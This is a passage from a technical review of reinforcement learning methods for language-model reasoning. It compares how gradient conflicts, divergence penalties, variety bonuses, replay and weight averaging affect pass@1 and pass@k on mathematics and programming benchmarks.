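In the worked example, q = 0.2, m = 0.3, B = 0.7, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.7. This gives k* = 2.94, and the inner product indeed turns negative at k = 3. A larger share of conflicting problems lowers the threshold. However, the formula assumes a clean gap in difficulty between the conflicting problems and the rest, which real training sets may not have. Without the gap, the identity still holds, but a larger k no longer guarantees a conflict.

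This analysis describes one small step from one fixed model. The step changes both the weights and the agreement scores, so pass@1 could later level off or recover.

### Measuring the gradients

Barakat and colleagues first tested the theory on two existing reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, without training them further. They drew 2,000 problems from MATH, sampled 32 responses to each and kept only the easiest and hardest problems. For the Llama model, these were 464 problems with a success rate above 85% and 86 with a rate below 10%. For the Qwen model, they were 627 problems above 85% and 29 below 5%.

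Agreement scores were mostly negative for hard problems and mostly positive for easy ones. With equal weights, the average score was 0.0028 for Llama and 0.030 for Qwen. With pass@k weights, the averages fell to −0.0011 for Llama and −0.27 for Qwen. Llama's pass@k-weighted average was also negative under every other pair of difficulty cut-offs tested.

The filtering makes a conflict easier to find. Pass@k training would have given the discarded problems with middling success rates little weight anyway, but they often contribute a lot to the pass@1 gradient because success rates near one half are the easiest to shift. Without them, agreement is measured against a pass@1 gradient that ordinary training wouldn't follow. The researchers also computed gradients only for the model's final hidden layer.

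The hard problems' gradients are also noisy. Their reported weights of about 12, 4 and 1 match problems solved once, twice and three times in 32 attempts, so 38 of the 86 hard problems in the Llama test had only one correct response to learn from. The test shows that a conflict can occur in real models, but it is weak evidence of how often conflicts occur.

A smaller test on programming found negative interference in 5.6% of problem pairs for Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the HumanEval benchmark and in 23.3% for Llama-3.1-8B on 60 problems from MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. Most of the strongest cases were between two easy problems, which pass@k training gives very little weight. The strongest pair on HumanEval was two problems that the model solved in every sample. A success probability of exactly 1 can't rise, so its true gradient is zero, and an interference score for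 such a pair is probably mostly sampling noise.

### A training run that lowered pass@1

The second test avoids the filtering. Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on pass@8 for 500 steps and repeated the run five times, each time with a different random set of 2,000 MATH problems. They tested the model on all 500 MATH-500 problems, none of which were in the training data, with 32 responses per problem. At each checkpoint, they also computed the cosine between the pass@1 and pass@8 gradients on those problems.

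| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Cosine between the gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.1% | 83.8% | 0.03 |
| 125 | 69.8% | 84.5% | −0.07 |
| 250 | 69.2% | 85.0% | −0.15 |
| 375 | 68.5% | 85.0% | −0.13 |
| 500 | 67.7% | 85.5% | −0.25 |

Pass@8 rose by 1.65 percentage points and pass@1 fell by 2.40, each with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.49. The gradients of the two metrics were nearly at right angles at the start, so the conflict developed during training. Pass@1 fell faster as the cosine between the gradients became more negative, dropping 0.3 points over the first 125 steps and 0.8 over the last 125.

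Here pass@1 fell below the starting model's, which neglecting easier problems wouldn't cause on its own. Such neglect can make pass@k training do worse than pass@1 training even without interference. The earlier comparisons in mathematics and programming mostly measured pass@1 against a run trained on pass@1, so they can't separate slow progress from damage.

However, the experiment has no matching run trained on pass@1, which would show whether this training set-up could improve pass@1 at all, or whether noisy updates caused some of the fall. The experiment also covers only one small model, one benchmark and one value of k. It used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones, here about 2.6 million. Problems might interfere with each other more than they would in full training because there are fewer weights to adjust, but the experiment did not test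 this.

### Are hard problems opposed or merely different?

The theory predicts that pass@1 will fall only if the gradients from hard problems oppose the average gradient. They might instead point in unrelated directions, and then giving hard problems more weight would do little for pass@1 but wouldn't lower it.

Some hard problems seem to be unrelated to the rest. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that a model solved less than 10% of the time before training. Between 17% and 30% of these, depending on the model, stayed below 10% after training, even though the model sometimes solved them during training. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the gradients on these persistently hard problems were not very similar to those on other problems. Giving every problem the same number of correct rollouts in each update didn't close the gap between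 these problems and the others.

The same study suggests another way emphasizing hard problems could do harm. GPT-5-mini often rated the reasoning behind correct answers to the problems that stayed unsolved as incoherent or mistaken. Pass@k training gives its largest weights to rare successes, so it could reinforce bad reasoning that happened to reach the right answer. Chen, He and Zhao didn't train on pass@k, so this remains a conjecture.

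A cosine near zero doesn't rule out interference either. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) studied training on several subjects at once and found that the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed almost at right angles throughout, yet performance in mathematics later dropped. The paper looks for interference in particular parts of the network, which an average over all the weights could hide. Checking a single whole-model cosine before training could therefore miss a problem.

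### Possible remedies

Barakat and colleagues recommend checking the agreement scores of low-success problems before training on pass@k, and raising k cautiously. They also suggest capping the pass@k weights, reducing the weight of problems with negative agreement, or correcting any update that would lower pass@1. They haven't tested these remedies in training.

The worked example suggests that capping the weights may not prevent pass@1 from falling. A cap of 1 reduces the hard problems' weight from 5.6 to 1 but leaves the easy problems' weight at 0.002. The step becomes shorter but still lowers pass@1.

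In the example, it works better to correct the update with gradient surgery, which removes the part of one gradient that opposes another. Here that means adding 0.67 times the pass@1 gradient to the pass@8 gradient. To a first approximation, the corrected step leaves pass@1 unchanged, and it still improves performance on the hard problems at 64% of the original speed. In practice, both gradients are noisy estimates, so the correction would be less exact.

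*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) develops a version of this method for conflicts between whole domains. Its experiments also show that interference can be stronger in one direction. Training on mathematics before chat left chat performance 9.6 points lower than training on chat alone, while the reverse order lowered mathematics performance by only 1.3 points.

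### Can pass@k training cure interference?

Ordinary training favours easy problems at the expense of hard ones. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on pass@k would correct this and found that it lowered both pass@1 and pass@k on hard problems.

In a first experiment, easy problems interfered with learning hard ones. The hard set contained 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. After training on these alone, the model had a pass@1 of 13.6% and a pass@16 of 32.9% on them. Adding 256 easier problems to the training set reduced these figures to 8.2% and 23.8%. With about 1,000 easier problems, they were 2.2% and 25.1%.

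Hard problems get a smaller share of the training in a mixed set, which could explain part of the loss. But in an experiment that paired one hard problem with one easy problem, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one much more than a related easy problem of similar difficulty, even though the hard problem's share of training was the same.

Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, an idea from *Ray Interference* (2019), a study of why reinforcement learning sometimes stalls. Ray interference occurs only when tasks interfere with each other and the model's current ability affects the data it learns from. RLVR meets the second condition because a problem the model never solves produces no correct rollouts, so nothing counteracts updates on other problems that make it harder to solve.

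They then replaced the ordinary reward with the simplest scoring rule from *Pass@K Policy Optimization*. As k increased, the model solved fewer of the hard problems within eight attempts, and its average reward per attempt fell too. This failure differs from the trade-off in the MATH-500 run, where pass@8 rose.

This is partly because a larger weight has no effect when no rollout succeeds. The scoring rule also gives wrong rollouts credit when another rollout in the group succeeds. With one success among eight rollouts, each wrong one gets (k − 1)/7 of the correct one's score, which is nothing at k = 1, three sevenths at k = 4 and the full score at k = 8. Qu and colleagues point out that this narrows the score gap between right and wrong rollouts, which slows learning when successes are rare.

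That second problem comes more from the implementation than from pass@k itself. The experiment used the scores as rewards in GRPO, which subtracts the group's average. At k = 8 with eight rollouts, every member of a successful group has the same score, so the subtraction leaves no update. Scoring rules designed to include a baseline, such as MaxPO, avoid this when the group is larger than k. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against this recipe but weaker evidence against pass@k as an objective.

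Problem difficulty also explains much of the contrast with ARC-AGI-1, where the models found some correct solutions to build on. On Qu and colleagues' hard set, showing the model the beginning of a written solution during training helped by giving it some successes to learn from.

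## Which changes to reinforcement learning raise pass@k without lowering pass@1?

Several changes to RLVR have raised pass@k above that of an ordinary run without lowering pass@1, and a few have raised both. Most of the evidence is for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and for 8 to 32 attempts per problem. At 256 attempts, the gains are smaller and less certain.

Training on pass@k and Fan's proposal to score a model's answers as a forecast both change the objective. The methods below keep the usual reward for a correct answer but change the penalty for moving away from the base model, add a bonus for variety, alter the update rule, or replay earlier successes.

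### Forward and reverse penalties

The usual penalty for moving away from the base model, again with weight β, is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If the base model produces solution i with probability bᵢ and the trained model produces it with probability qᵢ, there are two versions:

- reverse KL = Σ qᵢ log(qᵢ / bᵢ)
- forward KL = Σ bᵢ log(bᵢ / qᵢ)

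Reverse KL weights each solution by the trained model's probability, so a solution the model has dropped adds nothing to the penalty. Forward KL weights each solution by the base model's probability, so the penalty grows without limit as the trained model's probability of a solution approaches zero.

Suppose training cuts wrong answers to 1% in the earlier example, where the base model succeeds by algebra 30% of the time and by geometry 10%. If the model keeps the three-to-one mix of methods, the reverse KL is 0.86. If it drops geometry completely, the reverse KL is only 1.14. The forward KL is 2.09 if the model keeps the mix and 3.25 if it uses geometry once in a million attempts. Each further thousandfold drop in the use of geometry adds 0.69 to the forward KL.

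The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each model with the average of the two. It also counts solutions that only the base model produces, but it cannot exceed log 2, so the penalty for dropping one is limited.

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) propose DPH-RL, which replaces the reverse KL penalty with forward KL or JS divergence. The method computes the penalty on samples from the base model, so the model keeps training on solutions that the base model used. Li and colleagues report that DPH-RL improved pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics and on writing database queries, and prevented forgetting on other kinds of task.

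The DPH-RL paper argues that reverse KL actively narrows a model. The exact optimum would still keep the original mix of methods, but in practice training estimates the penalty from the model's own rollouts, so a method drops out of the estimate once the model stops using it. The difference between forward and reverse KL is also less clear in GRPO, because its usual way of estimating the penalty ends up minimising forward KL, as Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) note in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*. DPH-RL's advantage may therefore come as much from sampling the base model as from the choice of divergence.

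### When a penalty can't keep several strategies

Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* that a fixed KL or JS penalty can fail when one strategy earns more reward than the others. They define a strategy as a group of attempts that tend to become more or less likely together during training. These groups roughly match what a person would call a method, because correct solutions to MATH-500 problems reinforced each other much more when they used the same method than when they used different ones.

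The theorem applies to the mix of strategies that maximises average reward minus β times the divergence from the starting mix. If the best strategy's lead over the second best is large enough relative to β, the best one gets nearly all the probability.

Suppose two strategies start out equally common, one succeeds in 60% of attempts and the other in 55%, and β is 0.01. The optimum then leaves the weaker strategy with these shares:

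| Penalty | Share of the weaker strategy |
|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.0015% |
| Reverse KL | 0.7% |
| Forward KL | 9% |

Forward KL keeps far more of the weaker strategy, though that strategy's share also approaches zero as the gap grows. JS does worst because its penalty has an upper limit, but a larger β would compensate. If the two strategies succeeded equally often, all three penalties would leave them at 50% each.

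The theorem applies when the reward gap is large relative to β, and it treats each strategy's reward as fixed over a limited stretch of training, so it doesn't show that penalties are useless. Losing the weaker strategy lowers coverage only if that strategy solves problems that the stronger one rarely solves.

Huang and colleagues also tested both penalties with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B on four benchmarks each. Adding a JS penalty to plain GRPO raised average accuracy in five of the eight comparisons and lowered it in three. Adding a KL penalty instead raised it in three, lowered it in one and left it unchanged in four. These figures average four samples per problem, so they measure pass@1 and don't contradict the reported gains in pass@k.

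### Balancing strategies directly

Huang and colleagues propose Mesh Learning, which compares strategies with each other as well as with the starting model. Before training, a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes four short descriptions of possible methods for each training problem, without calculations or answers. Each description introduces a separate group of rollouts, so the model has to try all four methods. At test time, the model proposes its own method.

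A second component keeps the methods in balance. It measures each method's growth during training as the average log-probability of the method's correct attempts minus their average log-probability under the starting model. A softmax turns the four growth figures into shares that add up to one, and training penalises departures from equal shares. If one method has a share of 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, the penalty pushes the first down with strength 0.45 and each of the others up with strength 0.15. If all four grow equally, the penalty exerts no push, so it doesn't oppose general improvement.

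With Qwen3-4B, Mesh Learning averaged 86.8% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 81.6% for GRPO, and 56.7% on AIME26, compared with 43.3%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it averaged 73.4% on MATH-500, compared with 69.6% for GRPO. Huang and colleagues also report pass@128 gains on AIME25 and AIME26 of about seven points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and about 30 points for Qwen3-4B. On a 30-problem AIME set, 30 points is about nine problems.

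GRPO with the same method descriptions but no balancing penalty scored about the same as plain GRPO, so the descriptions alone didn't produce these gains. This suggests that the penalty contributes to them, although it may still depend on a stronger model to supply the methods. Several of the ordinary runs also lost accuracy abruptly late in training, so part of Mesh Learning's advantage may come from its stability.

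### Bonuses for variety

Rewarding a model for uncertainty is the simplest way to encourage variety, but it can also encourage varied mistakes. *Diversity-Aware Policy Optimization for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives a bonus for uncertainty only to correct rollouts. The bonus is the average entropy per token, weighted by 0.01. Averaging over tokens prevents the model from increasing its bonus just by writing longer answers.

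The bonus mostly raises the probability of unlikely tokens. It pushes a sampled token's probability up when it is below 1/e, or about 37%, and down when it is above. In a correct rollout, this strengthens an unusual step that led to the answer, but in a wrong rollout it could strengthen the step that caused the mistake.

Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. GRPO raised average pass@1 from the base model's 36.7% to 62.2%, and GRPO with the bonus for only correct rollouts raised it to 64.4%. Giving the bonus to all rollouts produced 63.2%. Giving only correct rollouts a bonus five times as large produced 61.7%, slightly worse than no bonus. Differences of about a point could be due to chance.

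On GSM8K, 92% of the equations in the base model's sampled solutions were distinct. GRPO reduced this to 75%, and adding the bonus raised it to 79%. More varied equations don't necessarily mean more coverage, so the experiment is better evidence about pass@1 than about coverage.

### How lost variety spreads to unsolved problems

Song and colleagues instead encourage variety in the final answers. Their method grew out of comparing the attempts a model makes during training with the same number of attempts from the base model, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B. After ten passes through the data with 16 rollouts per problem, for example, a model has made 160 attempts at each problem.

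The model being trained solved new problems faster than the base model at first, but by the end the base model had solved more of the training problems with the same number of attempts.

The model also gave fewer distinct answers to problems it had never solved. Those problems provide no reward signal for GRPO, so the loss of variety must have spread from problems the model had solved, which supports prompt interference. This spread is harmful because repeating a failed answer wastes an attempt.

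Final answers are easy to count because the base model gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per problem on average, even with many samples. Song and colleagues used these counts in two kinds of bonus.

The history bonus favours answers that have rarely appeared during training. If an answer has appeared N times on a problem, its bonus is 1/√N − b₀, where b₀ is a constant. With b₀ = 0.5, the bonus is positive for the first three appearances, zero at the fourth and negative after that. Without the constant, the bonus helped the model solve more training problems but didn't reliably improve test results, possibly because the model kept returning to answers that had already proved wrong.

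The batch bonus penalises each rollout in proportion to how many others in its group give the same answer. It targets pass@k more directly than the history bonus, which a model could earn by giving the same rare answer in every rollout. Both methods leave the final answer's tokens out of the bonus update, so the model can't earn the bonus just by writing a different number after the same reasoning.

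Song and colleagues trained both models on two sets of problems and averaged three runs for each combination of model and problem set. At the end of training, the batch bonus raised average pass@32 by 1.4 to 4.8 points over GRPO in all four combinations without lowering pass@1. The history bonus raised pass@1 in all four but lowered pass@32 in one.

Much of this advantage came from avoiding a late decline. For Llama on the harder training set, pass@32 peaked at 47.4% and finished at 36.2% with GRPO, while with the batch bonus it peaked at 46.9% and finished at 41.0%. When Song and colleagues compared the best checkpoint from each run, the batch bonus changed pass@32 by at most half a point in each of the four combinations, but still raised pass@1 by 0.5 to 1.1 points. Stopping GRPO at the right time would therefore have preserved about as much coverage as the batch bonus did, but this requires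 knowing when to stop.

### Larger updates for neglected solutions

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, introduce Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization (GGPO), which partly corrects GRPO's bias towards solutions that are already common. It uses an adjusted reward for each rollout,

R = r − β log(q / b),

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q and b are the rollout's probabilities under the current model and a reference copy. At the exact optimum of reward minus a reverse KL penalty, R is the same for every possible attempt at a problem. GGPO therefore trains the model to reduce the differences in R within each group. Its loss is

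β log(average of e^(R/β)) − average of R,

which is zero only when all the adjusted rewards are equal.

The resulting update gives each of the m rollouts a weight of w − 1/m, where w is proportional to e^(R/β) and the w's in a group add up to one. With β = 0.01, nearly all of the total w goes to the correct rollouts. Among those, a solution that has become twice as likely as in the reference copy gets half the w of one whose probability hasn't changed. In a group of eight with one correct rollout of each kind, the solution that has become more likely gets a weight of 0.21, the unchanged one gets 0.54, and the six wrong rollouts get −0.125 each.

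GGPO also shifts weight towards harder problems. In a group of eight rollouts, its total push on the correct ones is 1.75 times as large when one is correct as when four are. With GRPO, the total push is only about two thirds as large when one is correct as when four are.

Zhang and Zhang trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 8,000 updates and tested it on 1,506 problems from five mathematics benchmarks. These are the results of one training run per method:

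| Attempts (k) | Base model | GRPO | AGRO | GGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2% | 42.6% | 45.1% | 46.6% |
| 4 | 38.6% | 56.1% | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| 8 | 47.4% | 61.4% | 62.0% | 66.2% |
| 16 | 55.4% | 65.7% | 65.9% | 70.5% |
| 32 | 62.7% | 69.4% | 69.2% | 73.9% |

AGRO is an earlier method that minimises the variance of the same adjusted reward. It improved pass@1 over GRPO but not pass@32, so aiming for the same optimum isn't enough to raise coverage. AGRO reinforces correct rollouts most strongly when half the group is correct, which suggests that GGPO's emphasis on hard problems accounts for some of its lead. Over three runs, pass@1 averaged 42.6% for GRPO and 46.6% for GGPO, with standard deviations below 0.2 points. With a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, a single run of each method gave 55.5% for GRPO and 57.0% for GGPO.

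GRPO may have been at a disadvantage in the main comparison because it was run without a standard correction for rollouts that an older copy of the model produced. GGPO was designed to learn from such rollouts, and ordinary GRPO handles them less well. When Zhang and Zhang trained only on a fixed set of old rollouts, adding the correction raised GRPO's accuracy on MATH-500 from 38.9% to 58.3% after 240 updates, compared with 59.8% for GGPO. The rollouts in the main comparison were much fresher, so the correction would probably have mattered less there, but it might have narrowed the gap.

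GGPO works well only if the reference copy is updated during training. Zhang and Zhang replaced it with the current model every 160 updates. When they kept the original copy throughout, average pass@1 fell to 33.0%, well below GRPO. Each replacement lets the model move further from the base model. In theory this needn't reduce variety, because exact optimisation at every stage would preserve the original mix.

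### Flatter solutions

*Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) uses sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours weights that small changes don't disrupt. Every few updates, the method moves the weights a short distance in the direction that increases the training loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, returns to the original weights and applies that gradient.

Kim and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, this slows the growth of the gap between common and rare correct solutions. In their measurements, the log-probability gap between a common correct solution and a rare one grew less during training than it did under GRPO, and the rare solution kept more of its probability.

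For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they also compared the problems each trained model solved with those the base model solved. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Outcome | GRPO | Flat-RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Solved before and after training | 57.7% | 61.2% |
| Forgotten | 6.3% | 2.8% |
| Newly solved | 5.4% | 6.3% |
| Never solved | 30.6% | 29.7% |

GRPO forgot slightly more problems than it gained, while Flat-RLVR gained more than twice as many as it forgot. But three of the five benchmarks are small AIME sets, and each counts as much as MATH-500 in the average. The drop in forgotten problems, from 6.3% to 2.8%, is equivalent to about five AIME problems.

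The pass@256 results have the same weakness. Over three runs, average pass@256 rose from 64.8% with GRPO to 67.3% with Flat-RLVR, but the confidence intervals overlap. On MATH-500, pass@256 fell from 72.7% to 72.5%. Nearly all the gain came from AIME, where random guessing would solve about 23% of problems in 256 attempts. Average pass@1 fell from 15.6% to 15.2%, which is also within the margin of error. The direction of the effect was at least consistent, since the method also raised average pass@256 when Kim and colleagues added it to two other RLVR algorithms and when they trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

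In programming, Flat-RLVR had higher coverage than GRPO but lower pass@1. With Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, GRPO raised pass@1 on MBPP from 42.3% to 56.7% and lowered pass@256 from 91.5% to 85.6%. Flat-RLVR recovered about two thirds of the lost coverage, reaching 89.6%, but its pass@1 was 54.5%. In mathematics, applying the sharpness step more often raised pass@k at large k but lowered pass@1.

### Replaying rare solutions

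Another way to protect a rare solution is to store it and keep training the model on it. This requires a way to tell solutions apart, which is difficult in ordinary mathematics because different methods lead to the same answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces ModeBench, a benchmark in which a program checks each solution and identifies which one it is. The tasks include colouring graphs, writing Python code and choosing ingredients under constraints.

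Variety can be measured separately from accuracy as 1 − Σ q_c², where q_c is the share of correct attempts that use solution c. This is the probability that two correct attempts use different solutions. With Qwen2.5-3B, variety fell in 14 of 15 comparisons covering three RLVR algorithms and five kinds of task.

Their replay method stores the first correct example of each solution the model finds to a training problem. Alongside the usual updates, it trains the model to imitate all the stored solutions equally, so a solution found once gets as much replay training as one found a thousand times. Replay doesn't require extra rollouts, but it does add training updates.

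In tests on Qwen2.5-0.5B with five runs per method, the MaxRL algorithm with replay scored 90% higher on pass@8 than Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. Replay also improved pass@8 and variety when d'Aliberti and colleagues added it to Dr. GRPO.

D'Aliberti and colleagues compared replaying a model's past successes equally with replaying them in proportion to how often the model had found them. Overall accuracy was about the same, although equal replay did raise pass@8 by 6.6 points on graph colouring. Proportional replay led to less variety, but any correct solution counts equally towards pass@k. Much of the overall gain in pass@8 therefore seems to come from replaying past successes at all, rather than from balancing them.

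Variety among correct solutions can also help when a task changes. In a further test, d'Aliberti and colleagues collected eight answers from a model, then removed a colour or an ingredient from the task. Models trained with replay were more likely to have at least one answer that still worked.

They also compared replay with a KL penalty that ties the model to its starting point. Strengthening the penalty preserved more variety but lowered pass@8. At the same level of variety, replay had a higher average pass@8 across the three kinds of task where the starting model's variety was measurable. The penalty did better on the Python and ingredient tasks, where the starting model already used many solutions. The penalty can preserve only variety that the starting model has, and replay only solutions found during training.

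### Where the gains hold up

The table lists the mathematics and programming results that include both pass@1 and pass@k. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@k, and a dash means the comparison is only with the standard run. The figures for the two bonuses are from the end of training.

| Method, model and training data | k | Runs | Base model | Standard run | Changed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
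| Batch bonus, Llama-3.1-8B, easier set (Song and colleagues) | 32 | 3 | – | 21.5%, 39.5% | 23.8%, 42.6% |
| Batch bonus, Llama-3.1-8B, harder set | 32 | 3 | – | 19.6%, 36.2% | 22.7%, 41.0% |
| Batch bonus, Qwen2.5-7B, easier set | 32 | 3 | – | 38.1%, 59.3% | 38.2%, 61.0% |
| Batch bonus, Qwen2.5-7B, harder set | 32 | 3 | – | 39.9%, 58.0% | 41.2%, 59.4% |
| History bonus, Llama-3.1-8B, harder set | 32 | 3 | – | 19.6%, 36.2% | 24.2%, 39.3% |
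| History bonus, Qwen2.5-7B, easier set | 32 | 3 | – | 38.1%, 59.3% | 39.1%, 57.8% |
| GGPO, Qwen3-1.7B (Zhang and Zhang) | 32 | 1 | 19.2%, 62.7% | 42.6%, 69.4% | 46.6%, 73.9% |
| Flat-RLVR, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (Kim and colleagues) | 256 | 3 | – | 15.6%, 64.8% | 15.2%, 67.3% |
| Flat-RLVR, Llama-3.2-1B | 256 | 3 | – | 6.5%, 48.4% | 6.5%, 50.4% |
| Flat-RLVR, Qwen2.5-3B | 256 | 3 | 16.7%, 60.8% | 18.5%, 59.4% | 18.2%, 61.4% |
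| Flat-RLVR, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, programming | 256 | 3 | 42.3%, 91.5% | 56.7%, 85.6% | 54.5%, 89.6% |

GGPO has the largest combined gain in pass@1 and pass@k among the runs with a base-model comparison. But GRPO was also almost seven points above the base model at 32 attempts, so the experiment didn't reach the range where GRPO loses coverage. GGPO can improve on GRPO by both measures, but the experiment didn't test whether the base model would overtake GGPO at several hundred attempts. Flat-RLVR was tested at 256 attempts, which is a harder test, but its gains there are less certain.

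GGPO, Mesh Learning and equal replay all make the reinforcement of a correct solution depend less on how often the model finds it. GGPO favours solutions that have grown less, Mesh Learning pushes up methods that lag behind, and equal replay trains the model on every stored solution equally. A fixed penalty for moving away from the base model restrains harmful and useful changes alike, so strengthening it can also hold back learning.

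These methods still depend on finding a correct solution. Mesh Learning uses a stronger model to help with this, while the bonuses and varying the first token of each attempt encourage a wider search. The methods are also hard to apply to some tasks. Counting final answers works when there are few possible answers, and equal replay needs a program that can recognise different solutions, but neither condition holds for long proofs or large programs.

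## Can training data or the mixing of model weights preserve coverage?

Both can preserve coverage, although most of the evidence comes from small models. Averaging the weights of an early and a late checkpoint and fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions have each raised both pass@1 and pass@k. But fine-tuning can also reduce coverage, much as RLVR does.

Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, tracked this narrowing in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B. They fine-tuned both models for ten passes on 30,000 rephrased problems from GSM8K and MATH, and sampled 100 attempts at each test problem. Pass@1 rose throughout training, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell. Gemma's attempts on GSM8K became more similar in their answers, their sequences of arithmetic steps and their embeddings. By the end of training, most of the probability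 on each problem was concentrated on a single line of reasoning.

Dang and colleagues suspect overconfidence is the cause, since sampling feedback can't be the cause here. Once a model fits its training examples, more training can still lower the loss by making the model more certain. They show this with a linear classifier that learns to separate two groups of points. Its weights keep growing after it has separated the training points perfectly, which pushes its predictions on test points, including the wrong ones, towards 0 or 1. Pass@1 on the test points rises while pass@k falls.

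### A bound from the spread of success probabilities

Gemma's success probabilities on GSM8K moved towards 0 and 1 in the same way, forming two peaks. If nearly all attempts at a problem give the same answer, p is close to 1 when that answer is right and close to 0 when it is wrong. Dang and colleagues connect this to pass@k with a bound that holds for k of 2 or more:

pass@k ≤ 1 − [(1 − pass@1)² + Var(p)]^(k/2),

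where Var(p) is the variance of p across problems. They call the average error rate, 1 − pass@1, the bias. The bound falls when either the bias or the variance rises.

The proof starts from the chance that k attempts at a problem all fail, which is (1 − p)^k, or (1 − p)² raised to the power k/2. Because k/2 is at least 1, Jensen's inequality implies that the average of (1 − p)^k is at least the k/2 power of the average of (1 − p)². The average of (1 − p)² equals the square of the average of 1 − p, plus the variance of p, which gives the expression in brackets.

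Fine-tuning lowered Gemma's bias and raised its variance. Dang and colleagues say the higher variance directly explains the drop in pass@k, but the bound supports only a weaker claim. The expression in brackets is the average chance that two attempts both fail, so the bound depends only on pass@2. If pass@2 rises while pass@32 falls, the bound rises too.

The bound is also loose when k is large. In the earlier example, training moved half the problems from p = 0.45 to 0.96 and the other half to 0. The bound on pass@8 drops only from 0.99 to 0.94, while pass@8 drops from 0.99 to 0.50. At large k, pass@k depends mainly on how many problems have p close to zero, which the variance measures only roughly.

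Some of the shortfall in pass@k comes from attempts that repeat the same answer, rather than from a lack of correct answers. Two ordinary attempts from the final Qwen-2.5-0.5B checkpoint included a correct answer 54.7% of the time. The checkpoint's two most likely distinct answers would have included one 73.0% of the time, though finding them takes many samples.

### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

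The remedy Dang and colleagues propose is to average the two sets of weights:

new weights = ½ × early checkpoint + ½ × late checkpoint.

The early checkpoint comes from the end of the first pass through the data. Other researchers introduced the method, WiSE-FT, in 2022 to make fine-tuned models more robust to unfamiliar data. It produces a single model of the usual size, so running the model takes no extra compute.

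With a suitable mix, the averaged model had a higher pass@1 than the last checkpoint and a higher pass@k than the early one. An equal mix worked reasonably well on every dataset tested, and with it both measures kept rising as the late checkpoint trained for longer. Raising the sampling temperature reduced the variance but made the average attempt worse. No checkpoint from ordinary fine-tuning reached the final averaged model's pass@k at any temperature tested.

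The extra coverage was also usable without a perfect checker. When Dang and colleagues chose among Gemma's attempts on MATH500 by majority vote or with a separate model that scores solutions, the averaged model did 5 to 7% better than the last checkpoint.

GRPO also reached a higher pass@1 with less data when it started from the averaged model rather than the last checkpoint. An early checkpoint with high pass@4 was a better starting point than the last one, but worse than the averaged model. These comparisons use pass@1, so they show that coverage at the start helps reinforcement learning (RL), but they don't show that the coverage survives it. Even ideal RL with a reverse KL penalty only keeps the starting mix of correct methods, so any wider mix would have to come from earlier training.

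### Restoring selected layers

*Not All Layers Need Tuning* (Zhang, Wang and Soh, 2026) proposes Selective Layer Restoration, which returns one block of consecutive layers to their pre-trained weights instead of averaging the weights of the whole model. The method starts from a model that has been through instruction tuning and similar training, and it requires no further training.

They choose the block by trying every possible one on prompts that ask for a random digit or letter from a given range. They pick the block that spreads answers most evenly over the range while keeping the probability of a valid answer at 90% or more of the original model's.

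They then tested each model on 100 GSM8K problems and compared restoration with averaging the pre-trained and instruction-tuned weights. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@64.

| Model | Original | Averaged | Layers restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5%, 66.3% | 13.6%, 80.0% | 15.4%, 94.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.4%, 72.6% | 28.0%, 76.8% | 32.2%, 90.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.1%, 26.3% | 8.3%, 44.2% | 21.2%, 84.2% |

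These large gains were measured only on 100 problems that the original model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. Almost any change to a model will raise its score on problems it got wrong. A restored model that could no longer solve half of what the original could might get the same scores, so the test doesn't show that restoration preserves pass@1. It also doesn't show that restoration works better than the method of Dang and colleagues, who average two checkpoints from one fine-tuning run rather than a pre-trained model and a finished one.

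Questions with many right answers, such as naming a national park in the United States, give a better idea of how much accuracy is lost by restoring layers. Restoring six middle layers of Llama lowered the share of correct answers from 98.6% to 96.8%, but raised the share of possible right answers found within 128 attempts from 20% to 46%. Restoring the first six layers instead changed almost nothing. Restoring the last six lowered the share of correct answers to 90.1% and raised the share of possible right answers found to only 27%.

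### Several solutions to each problem

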